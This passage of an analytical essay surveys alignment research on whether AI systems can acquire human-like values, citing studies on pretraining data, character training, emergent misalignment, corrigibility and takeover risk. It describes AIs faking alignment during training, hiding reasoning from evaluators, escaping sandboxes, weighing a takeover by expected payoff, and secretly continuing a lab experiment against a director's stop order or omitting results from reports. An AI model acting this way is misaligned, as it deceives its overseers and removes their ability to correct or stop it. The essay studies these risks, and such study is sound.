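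Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the discussion of AI in a model's training data matters. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training data.

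They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to itself. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For some of the situations the invented documents described similar ones, and for the rest they did not. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

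| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples lasted after all four models went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

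More surprisingly, after the further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs was *less* misaligned than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid.

The 45% rate may partly reflect a small model's confusion, since a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The fall to 9% is harder to explain that way. Each situation in that column had about 2,800 invented documents in which an AI made the right choice, which looks a lot like teaching to the test, but the rate fell just as steeply in the situations without such documents. The study measured what a model predicts an AI assistant will do when someone spells out both options. It didn't test whether the model would notice such a choice by itself during a long project.

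Even so, the result poses a problem for the strongest version of the contingency argument. Humans' innate endowment took millions of years of primate history to form, but changing 1% of a model's training data shifted its dispositions considerably.

### A written character as upbringing

After pretraining, developers train an assistant to have a particular character, which is closer to upbringing. Anthropic bases this on a written constitution and OpenAI on a document called the Model Spec, but neither company has published its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a version that anyone can use. It works like this:

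1. Someone writes about ten statements in the first person that describe the character. A humorous assistant, for instance, is willing to tease people as long as it stays respectful.
2. Another model reads the statements and answers a set of questions in character. The model in training answers the same questions without seeing the statements. The training then makes the first set of answers more likely and the second set less likely.
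3. The model in training writes 10,000 short pieces about itself, such as a biography that covers its values, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on what it has written.

Maiya and colleagues trained each of three small models from different companies to take on eleven characters. To measure the change, they asked each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and had another model guess the trait from its answers. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models that started out quite different ended up with much the same character. The trained characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters that came from instructions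 alone.

This method gives far more control over character than any parent has. But it also worked for the one character of the eleven that was a saboteur, which hides its malice behind helpful-sounding advice. A child's innate drives may limit how badly an upbringing can turn out, whereas this method gives a model whatever character the statements describe.

It is also unclear how deeply the training changes a model. When asked where to buy steroids, the original version of one model refused, and so did its caring, sarcastic and poetic versions, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. A model that has learned to sound loving might also act lovingly when nobody is talking to it, but testing its conversational style can't establish that.

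### Copying the mechanism of empathy

Some researchers try to reproduce in AI part of what makes people kind. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from evidence that the brain handles one's own experiences and other people's in partly the same way. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap than usual in a region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show less of it in response to pain.

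The method gives a language model pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal something and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The training makes the model's internal activity more similar for the two sentences, without ever directly rewarding the model for telling the truth.

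In the main test, the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal the same expensive object, and only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which room to try. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. A second test moved the conflict to a treasure hunt. The rates of deception were:

| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
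| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob had seen an object in one place and the model had seen it in another, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob believed it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time.

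The larger models did better, which is encouraging, but the smallest learned almost nothing that carried over to the treasure hunt. The numbers also seem to depend on details of the test. Another version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model.

More importantly, the test measures honesty, and a model can be honest with a burglar without caring about anyone. The method leads the model to treat Bob as it would treat itself. A person who did that would mind Bob's pain, because people mind their own. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about toes applies here. If a model has no pain of its own, making its picture of Bob more like its picture of itself won't make it sympathise with him.

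The same problem affects a proposal for reinforcement learners. Kuhn (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, suggests training an agent on a task of its own, then having it look for parts of its surroundings that behave as it might, treat them as other agents and work out what they are doing. This resembles the shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs lack, because the agent would use its own workings as a model for understanding others. Kuhn describes the proposal as a first step and says it would be hard to build, because in principle an agent could have caused any random physical event. Humans may also be too unlike the system for it to recognise them as agents. Even if it learned what people want, it could use that knowledge to deceive them, so it would still need a reason to care about them.

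### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also make a model's character much worse. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on computer code with security holes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later example, in which a model with 70 billion parameters was trained on risky financial data. Before the training it gave no misaligned answers to the test questions, and afterwards 40.7% of its answers were misaligned.

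The reason for the bad behaviour seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a computer security course. Writing faulty code to help a student teaches a model little about what sort of assistant it is, while slipping the same code to an unsuspecting user apparently teaches it that it is the sort that harms people.

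The same paper looks for that character inside the model. Its experiments found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that bad training in four unrelated fields had in common. These directions existed before that training. Removing them throughout the training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more fields made the misalignment worse.

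This suggests that a model trained on the work of millions of human authors has learned to imitate villains as well as decent people, and that a little further training can be enough to make it act like a villain. That is a serious difficulty for Byrnes's case of the language model, because imitation passes on the whole range of human social behaviour.

Human values seem to work rather differently. Plenty of people who cut corners at work are kind to their children, as shard theory would predict. Emergent misalignment spreads more widely through a model's behaviour, though not evenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training can predict which answers will go wrong. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow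 task equally well while behaving better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

Choosing training data with good intentions may not prevent misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even aligned training data can make a model misaligned. The experiments used four models and covered privacy, physical safety and gender equality.

It is reasonable to trust the direction of these effects more than their exact size, which is less certain than the percentages suggest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that emergent misalignment appears in models of many sizes and families, but that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. It also cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. Some of what looks like malice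 may be a general loss of ability. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, the rates also depended on the cut-off, but the models showed the same pattern of change at every cut-off used.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports an experiment in which researchers pushed the internal activity of the model trained on risky financial data in a direction associated with honesty. The model's score on an honesty test rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, well above the 56% it had scored before that training. Yet it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. Making a model honest evidently doesn't make it well-meaning, which is another reason not to read too much into the honesty that self-other overlap produced.

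### What systems in use can show

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of *Open Character Training*, knows these problems well and still judged current models favourably, as described earlier in the discussion of q. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he explains why that judgement doesn't reassure him about future models.

He describes three ways training could go wrong, and in early 2024 he estimated the probability of catastrophe from each. The first is that pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model. He put this at 5–10% but has since lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors with no goals of their own. The second, which he put at 10–15%, is that reinforcement learning might accidentally bring out a bad character. This has already happened in a mild form, when models that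 found ways to cheat on their training tasks went on to behave badly more generally, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. He says such characters have been easy to catch so far because they write down their bad reasoning and hide it poorly, but he expects more capable models to hide it better.

Hubinger gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. Training an AI to run a business for years rewards it for gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training might replace the character the AI learned from human writing with a planner that pursues its own goals. Such a planner would have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals, and training based only on results would then stop correcting it. Hubinger thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training but were clearly moving towards it.

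His account connects two of Byrnes's cases. A language model with a little reinforcement learning still gets most of its character from imitation. With enough reinforcement learning on outcomes, it may become the kind of learner that Byrnes expects to lack human-like social motives unless someone writes them in. A research AI would be a natural candidate for this training, because research projects are long and people judge them by their results. Good behaviour in today's chatbots is therefore only limited evidence of how a research AI would behave.

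Hubinger also sees a way to use the spread of narrow lessons for good. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents they had written about an imaginary type of AI that flatters the system that scores it. When they then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, it acquired the others too. He suggests describing a thoroughly good AI in the same way, training the traits that people can easily check, and hoping the rest follow. The results in *Alignment Pretraining* make this more plausible, though nobody has shown that it works for traits people can't check.

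Hubinger wrote before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes. Those incidents do not prove that the agents lacked human values, because there are at least two other possible explanations.

An agent might not have known it was doing anything wrong. If it mistook real computers for part of an exercise, or if nobody had told it where the limits were, the incident is weak evidence about its values. Investigators can test this explanation by repeating the situation with clear limits. If the agent made an honest mistake, it should then stay within them.

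Alternatively, training may have taught the agent to get a good score and to treat barriers as problems to solve. If so, it should stop trying to get past a barrier once doing so no longer affects its score. This wouldn't fully excuse the agent, because human scientists also have incentives to cheat, and most apparently don't make up data. The incentive would explain the agent's motive but not why nothing in it weighed against acting on that motive. The best evidence that the agent lacked concern would be a record showing that it understood it would harm someone or break a clear rule, and went ahead.

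Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. An agent that completes a research project honestly may care about honesty, but it may also have had no reason to cheat, or it may have recognised a test. Hubinger says that models are getting better at telling when someone is evaluating them. Even if they couldn't tell, testing would leave a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability p on each run, independently of other runs. The chance that n test runs show nothing wrong is

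(1 − p)^n

An agent that misbehaves in about 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without misbehaving. So a thousand clean runs are good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If a company ran 10,000 such agents on one task each, up to about 30 of them could still misbehave, assuming that real work is just like the tests. The percentages in the experiments above are also rates per question, so a model that picks the misaligned action 9% of the time does not have a 91% chance of having human values.

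For these reasons, Hubinger wants researchers to examine what happens inside a model as well as what it does. A more capable model can be better at pretending to behave well during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not *thinking* about the pretense.

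## Whether a safe research AI needs human values, and whether they would be enough

The shared-values reply makes people worry about research AI and the existence-proof argument makes them hopeful, but both assume that human-like values are what make a researcher safe. Developers might have an easier job than either argument suggests if an AI could be safe without such values. But if human values would not keep a very powerful mind safe, even perfectly copying a decent scientist might not produce a safe AI.

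### Carlsmith on alien motives

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argues that an AI can be safe without human-like motives. He does so in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay from November 2025 that responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he reconstructs it, their argument has three premises:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high scores in training.
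2. The world that such an AI would like best is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and create the one it likes best.

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses concepts that people have, even if no person has that motive. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paper clips, as people understand paper clips, would have a human-like motive in this sense. His argument still bears on the shared-values reply, because he doesn't require an AI to have human kindness.

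Carlsmith has some doubts that AIs will have alien motives, since language models learn concepts such as honesty early in their training. Still, he finds it plausible, and his main point is that such motives wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster. He accepts that a sovereign, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that people would trust to shape the whole future without being able to correct it, would probably create a worthless world if its values were slightly wrong. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions and never go "rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

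For this purpose, the future an AI most wants matters less than how it responds to a chance to go rogue. Carlsmith wants it to reject going rogue the way an honest person refuses to lie. Such a person won't lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells.

Carlsmith thinks a motive to reject rogue actions can tolerate errors, and he illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of cats. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort almost all photographs correctly. But if it searched for the most cat-like image possible, it might produce something bizarre, because an extreme search finds the places where its concept differs from ours. Rejecting rogue actions is like sorting photographs, while creating the best possible future is like searching for the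 most cat-like image. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI is dangerous only if those cases come up and its mistakes in them are catastrophic.

People have argued that human value is fragile, so that small errors in an AI's goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith points out that nobody has made a comparable case that an AI's refusal to go rogue is fragile. This is a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But a planning AI also searches for options itself. When Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025, an audience member objected that image classifiers don't search, while a more capable AI might search a vast number of possible actions and find exactly those on which its concepts fail. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, though he thought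 it might do less damage to a motive that only filters out actions.

### Why intermediate ability is the important case

Carlsmith is mainly hopeful about AIs that could do alignment research better than people but could not easily take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many motives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that such a motive is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover only if the AI has almost nothing to lose by trying.

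A simple model shows how much depends on ability. Let s be the chance that a takeover succeeds, G what the AI would gain by it, F what it would lose by failing, and I its dislike of the methods it would have to use. All are relative to what it gets by behaving well. It makes the attempt if

sG > (1 − s)F + I

Suppose G is 10, F is 20 and I is 3. If the chance of success, s, is 10%, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 21, so the AI doesn't attempt a takeover. If s is 99%, the expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss is 3.2, so it does. Its motives are the same in both cases, but its behaviour changes once s passes about 77%. Developers can keep s low by limiting what the AI can reach, so safety doesn't have to depend entirely on its motives.

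In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay in the same series, Carlsmith says developers should first make sure that an AI follows instructions where it can do no serious harm, and that it isn't faking this behaviour. They then need to make sure that it behaves the same way where it *could* do harm, and finally to write instructions that rule out going rogue. He would also like them to make an AI more intelligent only while it has no dangerous options, and to test it thoroughly before giving it any. Similarly, developers working with an emulation of a human brain would want to get to know it before giving it a dangerous job, and wouldn't give it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day it started the job.

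He concedes that alien motives make the plan harder to carry out. People can't easily predict how a motive they don't understand will apply in a new situation, and an alien goal is one obvious reason for an AI to start faking. He calls relying on such systems "extremely scary". He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will help people find a better way to build the next ones, so that nobody has to trust a superintelligence with alien motives.

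Another member of the audience described a situation in which this might fail. Halfway through a period of very rapid progress, an AI invents a new design that learns in a different way. A rival country has stolen the current system, so the company has two months to get the new one working, and the managers want to put a million copies of it in charge of research. Carlsmith agreed that a new design would be a good reason to doubt that the old safety methods still worked. This problem is especially serious for his approach to research AI, because the research AI may itself invent the new design.

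### Corrigibility and firm constraints

An AI can accept correction without doing everything it is told, though some people use "corrigible" to mean as obedient as a butler. Carlsmith is attracted to the model of an AI as a conscientious objector. It would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but still let the people in charge retrain it or switch it off.

Human scientists are not corrigible in this sense, since they resist being killed or brainwashed, so their record gives no evidence that a capable mind can be corrigible. It does show that minds that aren't corrigible can live together fairly safely, at least when none is much stronger than the rest.

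It is hard to keep a research AI corrigible when people also want it to pursue results over months or years. Carlsmith hopes it would do so only because its instructions require it, as a good person might work tirelessly to save a child because goodness requires it at the time. Even then, any limit on the AI's methods makes its task harder, and a good planner looks for ways round such obstacles. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI that may not use one method may choose the most similar method that nobody thought to forbid. For example, Barnett and Gillen's truthful system misleads people by choosing which truths to tell.

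Suppose a constraint blocks each harmful route with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. If the AI can find n routes, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.99^n

This is about 10% for ten routes, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. A constraint that works on a modest planner might therefore fail on a brilliant one that can find more routes.

Real constraints don't have to be so independent of each other. For example, an instruction to do nothing the overseers would object to if they understood it blocks many routes at once, provided the AI interprets it as a person would. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people could write such instructions, partly because they could ask other AIs to look for gaps. Limiting the AI's access also reduces n. Both measures work better when the AI has intermediate ability.

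Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a constraint. An AI that gives it too little weight will break it when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking it. A constraint can also stop working when an AI's understanding of the world changes. For example, the concept of lying that the AI learned in training may no longer fit that understanding.

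Yudkowsky has argued more generally that powerful AIs will act as if they were maximising one consistent goal, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose out. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. Carlsmith answers that a person can refuse to lie without having circular preferences at any one time. He adds that even if firm constraints do put an agent at a disadvantage, it may be too small to matter much, since charm and energy seem to affect people's success more than perfect consistency does. This is a good answer to the claim that capable minds can't have constraints, but constraints can still be a disadvantage, because an AI that isn't allowed to break the law will sometimes make less money than one that is.

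AIs might also become less corrigible over time. One questioner pointed out that a corrigible mind accepts changes to its values, including changes that make it less corrigible, while a mind that resists correction tends to stay as it is. Given long enough, all AIs might therefore become impossible to correct. Carlsmith replied that people could counter this by using corrigible AIs to make the next generation corrigible too, though they would have to keep doing so.

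### Applying the arguments to people

Suppose developers manage to give an AI human values. The economist Robin Hanson has criticised people who worry about AI for treating AIs as alien, because he thinks future humans will, by default, also have values very different from ours. In an essay, Carlsmith rejects some of this criticism but agrees that we should test arguments about aligning AI by applying them to humans.

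One of these arguments depends on a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it hard enough. Soares, for example, worries that slight differences in goals matter more as power grows. Yudkowsky imagines a future whose designers forgot about boredom, so that everyone repeats one perfect experience forever, and he considers such a future worthless.

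Carlsmith notes that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences in a simulation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have much in common today, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Either the argument exaggerates how fragile value is, or most people would also be dangerous with unchecked power over the universe.

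Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than a paper-clip maximiser, but he also concludes that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values can live together without knowing what each would do as a dictator, because laws and rivals prevent anyone from becoming one. Experiments on power give his caution some support, though they involve only small amounts of power. A balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect people if none of the AIs cared about them and people had nothing to bargain with.

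A commenter on the essay pointed out that adding powerful beings with different values to the world isn't always bad for us. If it were, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Differences in values seem tolerable when power is widely spread and people can gain from dealing with each other.

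If no living person would be safe with absolute power, an AI with that power would need to be better than any living person. Yudkowsky's sovereign has to meet this standard, since it must want exactly what humanity would want after much more thought. Carlsmith adds that instrumental convergence applies to this AI too, so it might see no reason to leave quarrelsome humans in charge. So excellent values alone would not make an AI corrigible.

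In his talk, he distinguished between behaving better than the average person does in everyday life, being safer than any human would be with absolute power, and being fit to have such power at all. He thinks the everyday standard may not be very hard to meet. It may be enough for a research AI that people can still check and stop, but it isn't enough for one that nobody can stop.

### More speed and freedom to change

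Speed could make human values less stable, even in a mind with little power. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would do a century's worth of reflection in a year. People's views can change a lot over a century, and the AI's overseers would have only a year to notice a similar change.

An AI could also change itself on purpose. Byrnes writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. People can protect their desires only in indirect ways like this, but an AI might edit the settings that control its own learning, since changing code is much easier than brain surgery. A caring person would refuse a pill that made murder seem acceptable. An AI that cared about people might likewise edit those settings to protect its compassion, which would also preserve any mistakes in it.

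Byrnes also doubts that compassion would be enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would care about their pleasure and not their wishes. He thinks Approval Reward works against this by making people proud of being honest and respecting others. He would not give an AI the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. A developer who followed his advice would be trying to improve on human nature, so they couldn't rely on the human record to show that the result was safe.

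He is unsure whether Approval Reward would still work in a mind that had nothing to fear from anyone, and he presents the question as a debate with himself. The pessimist says that he stays honest partly because he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, whereas a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist answers that people also want to look good to imaginary judges, such as a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash them. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power. The pessimist replies that people who lose all real contact with others do tend to behave erratically. Lee is weak evidence about a superintelligence because his power was far from absolute and he always needed other people.

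### Evolutionary debunking

Reasoning could also undermine an AI's human values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine a family of arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill:

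1. Natural selection strongly influenced some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it matches any moral truth.
3. So we have no good reason to trust those values.

Hamilton's rule can provide the claim about origins, because it explains why parents love their children without assuming that this love is morally correct. An AI could therefore use the same facts that explain why scientists care about others to conclude that it shouldn't care about them.

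The conclusion is highly controversial, and some philosophers reply that similar reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad don't assume that any such argument succeeds. Even a bad argument can change an AI's values, and a good one might show that the values its makers chose were wrong. Some philosophers try to debunk the belief that humans matter more than other animals by arguing that it comes from tribal instincts. An AI that accepted this argument might also reject the belief that friends and family have special importance, which has tribal roots too.

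Hiding these arguments from a research AI would probably not work. Their premises are scattered throughout science and philosophy, and an AI that could not reason about evidence and origins would be bad at research. If it noticed that someone had removed the arguments, it might infer that reading them would have changed its mind. If it were instead trained to accept some of the arguments and reject others, it might find a rejected one convincing and hide this until after its release, like a child with religious doubts who waits until she leaves home to explore them. It would also know that its makers had chosen its values, and it could use a debunking argument against their choice.

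Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because an incorrect response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They therefore want AIs that keep their values by default and let people correct them later. But they share Byrnes's worry that punishment in training may only teach an AI to resist correction secretly.

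To reduce this risk, they suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, developers train three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense. They give the copies invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad has no moral basis, and ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The copies aren't told that the person is fictional. One vote against would prevent the killing. The safeguard would be weaker if the three copies shared a fault, and it would be dangerous in situations where doing nothing causes harm, such as driving on a motorway.

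Human scientists can read debunking arguments and go on loving their children, perhaps because their love never depended on an argument. It isn't clear that an AI's concern for people would survive such arguments as well. Carlsmith discusses a related problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (dated January 2026 on his podcast page). He argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, so he wants AIs to resemble us in this one respect, the way they do philosophy.

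### An order to stop an experiment

Suppose an AI runs an automated laboratory that is testing a modified virus as a treatment for a fatal disease. Halfway through, the director tells it to stop and destroy the samples, because she fears that the virus could spread from person to person. The AI's estimate is that the treatment would save 10,000 lives if she is wrong and that the virus would kill a million people if she is right. If p is the probability that she is right, the expected number of lives saved by continuing is

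10,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000,000 × p

This is positive only if p is below about 1%.

An AI with human-like care would take the director's fear seriously, because it wouldn't want anyone to die. If it put p at 5%, continuing would cost 40,500 lives on average, and it would stop willingly. But if it put p at 0.5%, it would expect to save 4,950 lives by continuing. It would probably argue with her first, as a human scientist would. If that failed and it could carry on in secret, its compassion would be a reason to do so. Its disobedience would save thousands of people on average if its estimate were right, but if the true figure were 5%, a kind but overconfident AI would have made a terrible mistake.

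A corrigible AI would say that it disagreed and then stop, whatever it thought of p. Stopping protects people from the AI's errors but not from the director's. If p really is 0.5%, 4,950 more people die on average when the experiment stops. The director might also be lying about her reasons, perhaps to protect a rival treatment. A fully obedient AI would also help her falsify the records if she asked, while a conscientious objector would stop the experiment but refuse to falsify anything.

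Corrigibility could also fail because the constraint has a gap. The AI might stop its own tests but not mention samples it had already sent to another laboratory. Or it might have left worrying results out of its earlier reports, so that the director never had a reason to give the order. The constraint might also have too little weight. Suppose the AI treats disobeying an order as equivalent to losing 20,000 lives. With p at 0.5%, it expects to save 4,950 lives by continuing this experiment, which is fewer than 20,000, so it stops. If the treatment could save 100,000 people, it would expect to save 94,500 lives by continuing, and it would disobey.

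An AI with neither care nor corrigibility might have completing the experiment as its only goal. The value of p would then make no difference to it. Like the system that tested solar cells, it would have a reason to evade her order if it planned across the whole project. It might stop only if it expected to be caught.

All three AIs might therefore stop when the director is watching and the chance of disaster is 5%. To tell them apart, developers would need to know what each would do if it was sure the director was wrong and thought it could continue unseen. Even a corrigible AI might fail this test if it had learned an alien version of obedience, such as one that covers typed commands from the director but not a telephone call from her deputy.

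Developers could try to combine care with corrigibility. Care would lead the AI to warn the director about the virus before she noticed the danger herself, and corrigibility would limit the damage when the AI's judgement was wrong. But the more the AI cares about the patients, the stronger its reason to ignore her order. To remain corrigible, it would have to obey her even when it was almost certain that thousands of people would die as a result.
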